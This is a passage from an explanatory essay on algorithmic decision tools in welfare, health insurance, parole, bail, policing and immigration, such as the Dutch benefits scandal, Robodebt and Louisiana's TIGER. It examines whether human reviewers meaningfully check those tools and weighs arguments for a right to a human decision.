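The model's developers compared past applications that had proved correct with others that had not. The model assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them up to give the applicant's risk score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The tax authorities approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review.

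An official therefore handled the cases in which the state might act against someone, a safeguard that many rules require. But the official was not told why the score was high, and so could not tell whether an applicant had claimed for an implausible number of hours or had received the decisive points for being foreign.

The review also came too late to prevent harm, because the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone. The benefit covered up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes. If a nursery charged €1,000 a month, a parent receiving the maximum would have to find another €960 a month while waiting for an official to read the file.

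Careful review by an official gave parents little protection. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid and stop future payments over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, and an official who read a file thoroughly might well find such a mistake. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to treat these mistakes harshly.

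A second automatic rule applied after the human review. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authorities recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking for either. Parents with that record could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that some families lost their homes. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents and children, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

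The government argued that recording whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor. The argument is unconvincing because points for not being Dutch raise a person's score whichever other nationality they hold.

Amnesty rightly blames the model for only part of the scandal. Officials also used nationality when they selected people by hand, so replacing the model with these officials would not have ended the discrimination. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

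A model that learns from earlier checks can also make unequal selection look justified. Suppose 10 per cent of Dutch applicants and 10 per cent of foreign applicants make a paperwork error. If officials check 100 out of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 300 out of 1,000 foreign ones, they will find about 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. Even if the officials make no mistakes in their checks, a developer who treats every unchecked file as correct will conclude that foreign applicants are three times as risky.

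To protect an honest parent, the reviewer would have needed to know why the parent was selected and to have the authority to overlook trivial errors. Payments would also have had to continue until the review was over.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021, Amsterdam set out to show that a city could use AI against welfare fraud without repeating such failures. Its tool, Smart Check, assessed new applications for social assistance. According to the city's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, was trained on historical data, and labelled each application "research-worthy" or not. An enforcement department employee then checked the result.

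The first version was biased in testing. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on the project, says it unfairly targeted migrants and men. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others so that errors would fall more evenly.

The city then tried the revised model on real applications from April to July 2023. This time, according to the same commentary, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which presents an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, also reports bias against women in the pilot. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough, and dropped it.

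Reweighting can balance a model's errors on past applications, but next year's applicants may differ from past ones. Past applications are also a doubtful guide because staff found mistakes only among the people they chose to investigate.

The employee who checked each label could not have solved this problem. She might clear one wrongly flagged woman after another without learning that the model flagged women too often, because that pattern appears only when someone compares results across hundreds of files. Amsterdam found it because the city measured the pilot's results by group while it had not yet committed to using the tool permanently.

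The wider Dutch dispute continued in May 2026, when a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### Poland's three profiles

Poland's job centres used software to decide how much help to offer, so a low rating could deny someone support they needed. The tool used 24 questions about each unemployed person. Eight answers, such as age, sex and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, with more points indicating poorer prospects, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles.

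Under the law, support should be appropriate to a person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the law with internal documents and found that the labour ministry had tuned the formula to produce groups of chosen sizes and had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The ministry first aimed for a 20–60–20 split and later for 15–70–15. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) gives the shares the system produced in practice.

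| Profile | First target | Later target | Reported share | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20% | 15% | 2% | Mainly help with finding vacancies |
| II | 60% | 70% | 65% | The widest range of programmes |
| III | 20% | 15% | 33% | Very little in practice |

The ministry estimated that changing its target would change the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. The prospects of those affected had not changed. Like the score of 64 in Ana's city, the boundaries reflected how much help the state could afford, although each result looked like an assessment of the individual.

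Counsellors had the final say, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles in the early period, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About half of the counsellors had never changed a profile. The share of profiles changed was higher later, but still below 4 per cent.

Counsellors feared checks by the ministry and had to justify every change in writing, while accepting a profile took no explanation. Their interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. With so little time per interview, and 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014, even counsellors willing to write justifications had little chance to find reasons for changing a profile.

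A 2019 survey suggests that staff who leave a profile unchanged do not always agree with it. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, asked one member of staff in each of 190 job centres what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Of these, 18 per cent said they always corrected it, 40 per cent mostly did, 9 per cent did so about half the time, 24 per cent mostly left it alone and 9 per cent never changed it.

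If "mostly" means three times out of four, these survey answers imply that staff corrected nearly 60 per cent of the profiles they thought were wrong. The overall correction rate was 4 per cent, so they would have thought only about 7 per cent of all profiles were wrong. This is a rough estimate, because people may exaggerate their independence in a survey. It still suggests that many counsellors accepted the computer's answer because a five-minute interview had given them no firm view of their own, not because they knowingly gave way to it.

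Counsellors also influenced results in ways that the correction rate does not measure. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor recorded "too much competition" for people without an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as working around the system without openly correcting it. According to HIIG, some staff adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

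A workaround can protect someone from a bad form, but it can also hide a counsellor's prejudice. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against their profile. Some did not know they had been profiled. The ministry advised staff to conceal the list of answers because it feared people would cheat.

Poland abandoned the system for a different reason: the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018, in a case brought by the country's human rights commissioner, that parliament, not a minister, should have specified what personal data the tool could use. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the state audit office had also found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and that in a government evaluation 44 per cent of job centres called it useless in their daily work. Profiling ended in June 2019, according to Flaszyńska's *Profiling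 help for an unemployed person* (2020).

The ruling did not settle whether counsellors had really made the decisions. Parliament could have put the same 24 questions into a statute and still given counsellors the same five minutes. Austria's plan for its jobseekers at least called for managers to look for staff who never disagreed. But neither country showed that a job centre could give counsellors enough time to judge when they should disagree.

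### Doctors who sign an insurer's refusals

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to handle such claims. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that condition. Cigna paid the claims that matched, and its doctors signed refusals for the rest in batches.

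Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with about 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes reading each claim.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said PXDX was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. The timing matters, because the patient faces a bill rather than a missed test, but it does not show that a doctor considered the claim. On paper the design resembles the EU's travel authorisation scheme, in which software can approve an application but only a person can refuse one, though in 1.2 seconds a doctor can do little more than confirm the software's rejection.

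The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns care that a patient is still receiving. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. If that target applied to each patient, a predicted stay of 20 days would have less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff would still have to offset stays that ran longer than predicted with shorter ones.

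UnitedHealth replied that it did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide that staff used to tell families and carers what help a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. They alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed against refusals, but that more than 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. If both figures are right, patients would challenge only about 200 of every 100,000 refusals, and more than 180 of those would be reversed. That reversal rate is worrying, but it does not establish an error rate for the other 99,800 refusals, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

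In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim rests on plan documents that said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The court did not rule on whether nH Predict made them instead. Data on how often staff extended a stay beyond the prediction, and what happened to staff who often did, would help answer that question.

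Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, has since brought similar technology into its traditional scheme, which had seldom required prior approval. The WISeR pilot began in January 2026 in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments that the government considers prone to waste or misuse, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators.

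Under the pilot's rules, only a licensed clinician, not a machine, can decide that a request fails to meet Medicare's requirements. Doctors can resubmit refused requests with more evidence. Parents in the Dutch childcare scheme had worse terms, because officials stopped payments first and would not say what was missing.

But the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. Medicare says it will also judge them on the quality of their decisions, which may offset the incentive to refuse. Under the rule, a clinician must make the decision, but there is no minimum time they must spend on it. They could comply with an hour's work or, as at Cigna, with a signature. Publishing how long clinicians spend on refusals and how often they reject the software's advice would be more informative than publishing an overall approval rate.

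### Robodebt and the missing reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated benefit debts without requiring an official to check them or sign them off. Centrelink, the benefits agency, had long compared the income people declared with their tax records. When the figures differed, an official would normally investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. From 2016, the agency's system instead sent people a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove their earnings, the system calculated a debt.

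The method was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total, which the system divided evenly across the year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then correctly claim benefits for the next 13, when she had no work. The system would spread her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and wrongly show undeclared income for the whole time she was on benefits.

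In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on this averaging was not valid. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

Having an official approve each letter before it was sent would probably not have helped. The agency reportedly went from about 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 a week once staff no longer investigated each one. At ten seconds a letter, two officials could have approved a week's output in 56 hours between them. For each letter, they would have seen an annual income, a fortnightly average correctly calculated from it, and a declared amount that did not match the average.

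An official who spent an hour on each case could have asked for payslips and found that the woman had no job while she claimed. Checking 20,000 cases a week this way would have taken more than 500 full-time staff. Unlike a ten-second check, it would have forced the agency to hire those staff or send far fewer letters, and either would have protected people whom no official ever met.

Time alone would not have been enough, however, because many people no longer had payslips from years earlier and some employers had closed. If the official had been instructed to use the average whenever better evidence was missing, they could have spent an hour on the file and still raised the same unlawful debt.

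## Policing, immigration control and parole

In Louisiana, most prisoners whom software rates as a moderate or high risk of reoffending can no longer ask the parole board to release them early. The board still decides who gets parole, but only among prisoners who can still apply.

### Louisiana's bar on parole hearings

The software is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department built it about ten years ago with researchers at Louisiana State University and a $1.75 million federal grant. They wanted to identify the prisoners who most needed addiction counselling, therapy or job training, so a high score was meant to bring a prisoner more help.

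TIGER mostly measures facts about a prisoner's past, such as their offences, work history, age at first arrest and earlier breaches of parole. ProPublica investigated the tool with Verite News in 2025 and reported that it gives no credit for anything people do in prison to reform.

A low risk score could help someone win release. LSU describes how one supported the case of Andrew Hundley, who received a life sentence for a murder committed at 15 and won parole in 2016. Officials routinely used the scores in parole cases from 2018, but the board could still release people with higher scores. In 2021 it heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who was rated a moderate risk. His prison's warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him.

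In 2024 Louisiana made a low-risk rating a general condition of parole. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions, which also include three years without a major disciplinary offence and 100 hours of pre-release courses where the prison offers them. The panel must also vote unanimously. Some prisoners already needed a low rating before the act, as Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) shows. A companion law, summarised in *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for most offences committed from 1 August 2024, so the rating matters mainly to people who committed their crimes before that date.

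The digest makes the rating a condition for *granting* parole, which a panel could in principle check at the end of a hearing. In practice, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), officials may schedule a hearing only once a prisoner has met the risk threshold and the other requirements.

Calvin Alexander had the same score as Allen and a similar criminal record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. In prison he had trained for a trade, taken anger management classes and started drug treatment, and he believed he had done everything the board asked. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible.

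By 2025 Allen had spent almost four years out of prison, worked as a truck driver and kept to the terms of his parole. His success does not prove that the tool had misjudged him. If 40 in every 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 do not, and the board cannot tell from the score who they are. A hearing gives the board other evidence, such as a warden's opinion, but Alexander never got the chance to present any.

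About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, though not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of a risk score. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state used scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

The senator who wrote the law argued that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones, but the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. A more reasonable argument for the law is that legislatures have always decided who may apply for parole, for example by excluding certain crimes. But a prisoner can read a list of excluded crimes, whereas Act 11 refers only to a validated tool that the head of the corrections department has approved. This seems to let the department change who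 gets a hearing by replacing the tool, without a new vote by legislators.

The law professor Sonja Starr raised a constitutional objection, because states may not make a punishment harsher after the crime and courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence.

### Fewer hearings and fewer releases

In January 2026, ProPublica compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before and found a steep fall. Landry had campaigned for the changes.

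| | Two years before | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

If the board had kept granting parole at the earlier rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. So fewer hearings and tougher votes both reduced the number of releases. The score is only one reason there were fewer hearings. The stricter disciplinary rule also excluded people, and the board's executive director points out that reforms in 2017 had already released many of the easier cases.

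Many prisoners whose high scores bar them from a parole hearing will still leave prison early, because state law gives them time off for good behaviour. In 2025 the board started checking whether such people need special conditions of supervision.

According to the board, about 23 per cent of the people it paroles return to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. Part of the gap exists because the board picks people who are likely to do well, which is the skill a parole board needs. The new law lets the board use that skill on fewer people.

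Louisiana has since waived the score for prisoners facing deportation. *Act No. 158* (2025) created a separate parole hearing for them that does not require a low rating. The governor and the local district attorney must approve each hearing. In August 2025 a panel heard nine men for a few minutes each and paroled all of them, although only one would have been eligible under the ordinary rules (ProPublica and Verite News, *Louisiana Virtually Eliminated Parole. Now It’s Releasing Prisoners to Deport Them*). The board's director called this a fundamentally different kind of parole. The distinction is reasonable, since a tool that predicts reoffending in Louisiana matters less for someone who is leaving the country.

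The rule still applies to everyone else. The *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) still lists a low-risk rating among the requirements for people who offended as juveniles. In Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), Hundley, who now runs a charity for released prisoners, welcomed several small reforms but saw no "broader change in direction".

### The Dane County trial

At a bail hearing, by contrast, the judge sees every defendant whatever the score, so the tool can affect the outcome only by influencing the judge. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then combines the three scores with local policy to recommend cash bail or, in Wisconsin, a "signature bond" (a written promise to return).

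In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues describe their test of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA's scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Either way, the judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job or family.

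Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions in 1,891 cases with the tool's recommendations. The percentages in the last three rows are calculated from their counts.

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
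| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

By the formula applied earlier to Ana's caseworkers, the Dane County judges adopted the tool's recommendation in at least 19 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, compared with at least 81 per cent in the simulated hiring task. Some of the judges' changes were towards cash bail and others away from it, so they almost cancelled out and the overall use of cash bail stayed the same. This helps to explain why Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions, even though the advice apparently changed some of them.

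At one hearing, a prosecutor wanted $300 in cash from a man who had missed a court date and had several cases pending. PBS Wisconsin reported that the court official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. The official used the advice to settle a close decision, as did the participants choosing between equally qualified candidates.

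Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with the advice and those made without it. They counted a decision as a mistake if the judge released someone on a signature bond who then caused trouble, or required cash from someone who would have caused none. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but the two groups of cases were alike at the start, so the researchers could calculate the difference in accuracy between them without knowing how accurate either was.

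Always following the tool would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

There was some weaker evidence that the advice made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, although the tool does not use a defendant's sex.

These interim results come from the first year of a two-and-a-half-year trial. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The design may also understate the tool's influence. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn which facts affect it and apply that knowledge to the other half, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers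 In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how such changes in judges' behaviour and the way an experiment allocates cases can together alter the measured effect.

### Judges in Kentucky, Virginia and elsewhere

Kentucky put more pressure on its judges with a 2011 law that required them to consider a risk score and to presume that low- and moderate-risk defendants should be released without paying. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but only 29 per cent were.

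The law changed how judges set bail, but it raised the number of people released only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits within a few years. Missed hearings and new crimes also rose a little. Because the score and the legal presumption took effect together, the study cannot separate their effects. It also shows no gain in accuracy that would let a court release more people without more missed hearings or new crimes.

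Local habits also affected detention. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's finding that, before the law took effect, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to stay in jail than urban ones. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for such regional differences.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had a better result. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the county released more defendants without a rise in missed appointments or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the assessment may account for only part of the improvement.

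Virginia gave judges scores predicting defendants' risk of reoffending, for use in sentencing. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges used the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, so this leniency was a mistake by the tool's standard. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old has a reason for leniency that doesn't depend on the risk of reoffending.

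Some judges are much better than others at deciding when to overrule a tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

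*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a possible reason for the difference. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misbehaviour. The better ones seemed to choose more useful facts from the file. Ten per cent of the 62 judges in the sample is only about six people, so this suggests what good judges do but is not yet a basis for training others.

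These judges look worse than those in Dane County, whose decisions were more accurate than the tool's, but both results can be true. The Dane County formula's main error was recommending cash bail too often, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a judge gained no advantage from being more lenient overall.

### Facial-recognition matches and wrongful arrests

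Police forces in the United States commonly call a facial-recognition match an "investigative lead", which suggests whom to investigate but does not by itself justify an arrest. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. Software had matched an image from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him, and the report on the match included a warning that it was only a lead. Detectives then showed a line-up containing the photograph to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video, and she picked Williams. He spent about thirty hours in custody.

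The line-up could not properly test the match, although on paper a detective had followed up the lead and a witness had confirmed it. Software that searches millions of photographs returns the faces most similar to the image, whether or not the thief's face is among them. A witness who compares the same poor image with one lookalike and five other people will probably choose the lookalike.

The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. No one can calculate an error rate from these cases, because few departments record how many searches they run or what follows. The arrests show that some officers treat a match as an identification despite the warning on the report.

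Detroit accepted a more useful rule when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match or a line-up held straight after one. They need separate evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the crime scene.

### Spain's risk ratings for domestic violence

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. After the woman reports him, an officer fills in a questionnaire that the system uses to rate the risk. It has used five levels, from negligible to extreme. The level affects how closely the police protect her, and officers may raise it if they think the software has underestimated the danger.

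Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 per cent of cases. As with the Polish job centres, this figure does not show how often officers disagreed with the rating but kept it without saying so. The officer who accepts the rating also entered the answers used to produce it, and those answers may already reflect some of the officer's own judgement.

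A rating that is too low is dangerous because the woman gets less protection and there are fewer chances for anyone to notice the mistake. In 2024, The New York Times reported on an official review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them as facing negligible or low risk.

That does not prove that officers alone would have done better. If most women receive low ratings, even a good tool will have rated some future victims low. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 women have a low rating and one in 3,000 of them is later killed, compared with one in 500 of the rest. There would be 30 deaths in the low group and 20 among the others, even though the tool had correctly separated out a group at six times the risk. To judge the officers' contribution, Spain would need to compare outcomes for women whose ratings they raised with outcomes for similar women whose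 ratings they left unchanged.

### An American detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a tool in 2013 to advise officers on whether to detain people during their immigration cases. It assessed the risk that someone would abscond or endanger the public, and could recommend detention or release. Officers and their supervisors made the final decision.

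Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had changed the software in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release. Civil liberties lawyers in New York later obtained records showing that about 47 per cent of people there whom the government considered low-risk were released until June 2017, compared with about 3 per cent between then and September 2019.

Officers kept their formal power to release people throughout, but some may have stopped using it because the software no longer recommended release. The change came as a new administration was demanding more detention, so the same policy may have shaped both the officers' decisions and the software's recommendations. In either case, frequent agreement between them would be poor evidence that officers were checking the advice. Someone who saw only the recommendation to detain could also have mistaken a policy for an assessment of the individual.

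### The Home Office's visa and enforcement tools

The UK Home Office withdrew a visa tool in 2020. The government's independent borders inspector had warned that the tool might end up deciding applications in practice. Critics argued that a nationality's high-risk rating could sustain itself, because past refusals and immigration breaches helped determine the rating, and closer scrutiny of high-risk applicants led to more refusals. The same feedback could occur in the Dutch benefits model.

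The ministry now has another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends whose cases immigration enforcement staff should pursue. Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. The tool can use data including a person's immigration history, criminal convictions and health.

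Staff must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation from IPIC but can accept one with a click, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, as it did in Poland. The Home Office replied that the tool applies fixed rules to organise the workload and that an official reviews every recommendation.

That answer leaves open how much the review involves. A manager can learn from the written explanations why staff rejected some advice, but has no matching record of why they followed the rest. Even a perfect reviewer would not remove the effect of the ordering, because if staff have time for 100 cases this month, the tool influences which 100 people face possible removal first.

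The ministry could reduce the imbalance with little extra work by asking staff to explain their decision in one sentence in a random tenth of cases, whether or not they agree with the tool.

### New prison projects in Michigan and Britain

Michigan was due to start testing a new prisoner classification system in some of its men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The state assigns each prisoner to one of four security levels, which affect how freely they can move and whether they can take certain courses. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the new system will use continuously updated data and that officials expect it to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately. Officials have not explained how they calculated this figure.

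Updated data would be an advantage over TIGER, because a prisoner's level might fall if they behave well. Officials have said they will assess the pilot before deciding whether to use the system more widely, but they have not said whether staff will be able to override a classification. People may therefore decide whether the system is used without reviewing how it classifies each prisoner.

The classification could affect prisoners long after the pilot. If the system wrongly places a prisoner at a high level, they may miss a training course and then have less to show a parole board. TIGER's history is a reason to decide now what else officials may do with the score. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026), from the US policy organisation the Council on Criminal Justice, similarly notes that the same technology can raise different questions depending on its purpose and how much oversight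 is available.

The British government is using AI in its scheme for releasing prisoners early, according to The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026). How much this leaves for people to decide depends on the task. Working out a release date from a sentence and a fixed legal formula is clerical work, and an official can check the software's answer with a calculator. But if software rated which prisoners are safe to release, the decision would need the kind of hearing that Allen had and Alexander lost.

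## Must a person consider everyone who is screened out?

Louisiana's parole board never heard Calvin Alexander, because software had rated him too high a risk. One could object to that even if the rating was accurate, since nobody listened to what he had to say. According to *The right to human decision*, authorities governing most of the world's population have endorsed a right to have a person review important decisions made by AI. The argument for applying such a right to screening runs as follows:

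1. Whatever settles that nobody will consider a person has decided that person's case.
2. A high-stakes decision requires someone who can hear the person's reasons and answer for the result.
3. A screening tool can do neither.
4. So a person must consider everyone whom a tool screens out.

Ben is a useful test. He ranked 5,000th of 10,000 for the graduate scheme, and nobody opened his application.

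### Has the sift decided the case?

The ranking was enough to reject Ben, so it's hard to deny that it decided his case, though one could still deny that it treated him badly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, compare a CV sift to a sports league with playoffs. A team that misses the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it had a chance when the season began. They argue that applicants likewise have an opportunity while they prepare their applications, even if no recruiter reads those applications.

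This is a good answer to the claim that Ben never had a chance. But the regular season decides which teams cannot win, so the comparison supports the first premise. A team also knows the rules of its matches, whereas Ben may not know what the tool selects for.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a human reading is worth much to someone who still doesn't get the job. It might bring encouragement or interview practice, but not if the applicant never hears about it. If that is right, the 8,850 unsuitable applicants below the cut-off would gain little from a reading. The case for human reading then rests mainly on the 150 suitable applicants who are also below the cut-off, whom nobody can identify in advance.

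Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, and the ICO both reject another argument an employer might make, that people decided Ben's case when they built the tool. If choosing the type of model and the training data were enough, every machine decision would count as human and the right to a human decision would mean nothing. Huq therefore takes the right to require that a person exercise judgement after the tool has classified the individual, and then asks why that timing should matter.

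### Must somebody hear reasons and answer for the result?

Institutions rejected people without hearing their cases long before they had software. A university may reject everyone below a certain grade, and a grant office may reject every late application. If every high-stakes decision required someone to hear the individual's case, these rules would be wrong too.

A supporter of the argument could accept that, but it seems more plausible that a published rule meets the need in another way, since applicants know the required grade in advance and the university can defend it. A score learned from past employees may give Ben neither advantage.

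Huq's article considers whether individuals have a right to a human decision when the government makes decisions about them. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, calls it the most significant systematic treatment of the question. Huq tests four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of reasoning the state owes people, and wider social effects. He concludes that none justifies the right in general.

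On accuracy, he points out that US courts don't recognise an individual right to the correct result. They ask whether a process keeps the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes than people do would better meet that standard. Whether a tool makes fewer mistakes depends on the setting. The judges in Dane County were more accurate than their tool would have been alone.

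Huq is also sceptical that human review protects dignity. Someone who appears before a hurried official has to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike them, and an impersonal machine might be less humiliating. This is a strong objection to forcing a human encounter on everybody, but a weaker one to offering it, because people who would rather avoid the official can decline.

At such a hearing, people may want to correct a fact, as Ana would if the city used a tax record from before she lost her job. Or they may accept the facts and ask for an exception to the usual rule.

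Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. This right would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. He would still not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgement, or where there is no measurable proxy for what matters.

In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions come true at the stated rate. Suppose the graduate scheme's tool gave each of the 9,000 rejected applicants a 1.7 per cent chance of being suitable. Because 150 of them are suitable, the tool would be almost perfectly calibrated for that group, and all 150 would still be rejected. Huq's right covers more than calibration in this narrow sense, but someone who holds a document that would change their own result still needs a way to present it, even if the tool performs well across thousands of people.

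An appeal could provide that by letting Ben ask a person to read his application and consider his explanation, even though nobody did at first. The second premise then supports a duty to consider everyone who asks, as long as they can ask before the posts are filled.

The other half of the premise is that someone must answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that people play in automated systems. A person may be there to correct the software, take over when it fails, explain its decisions, protect people's dignity, take responsibility, show that something has been done, slow the process down, keep a job, or help others use the system.

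These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the software reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker in this last role, who protects the system's designers or buyers.

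The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how this happens. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) recounts that the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the department's facial recognition was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators were at fault, but they had not chosen the software.

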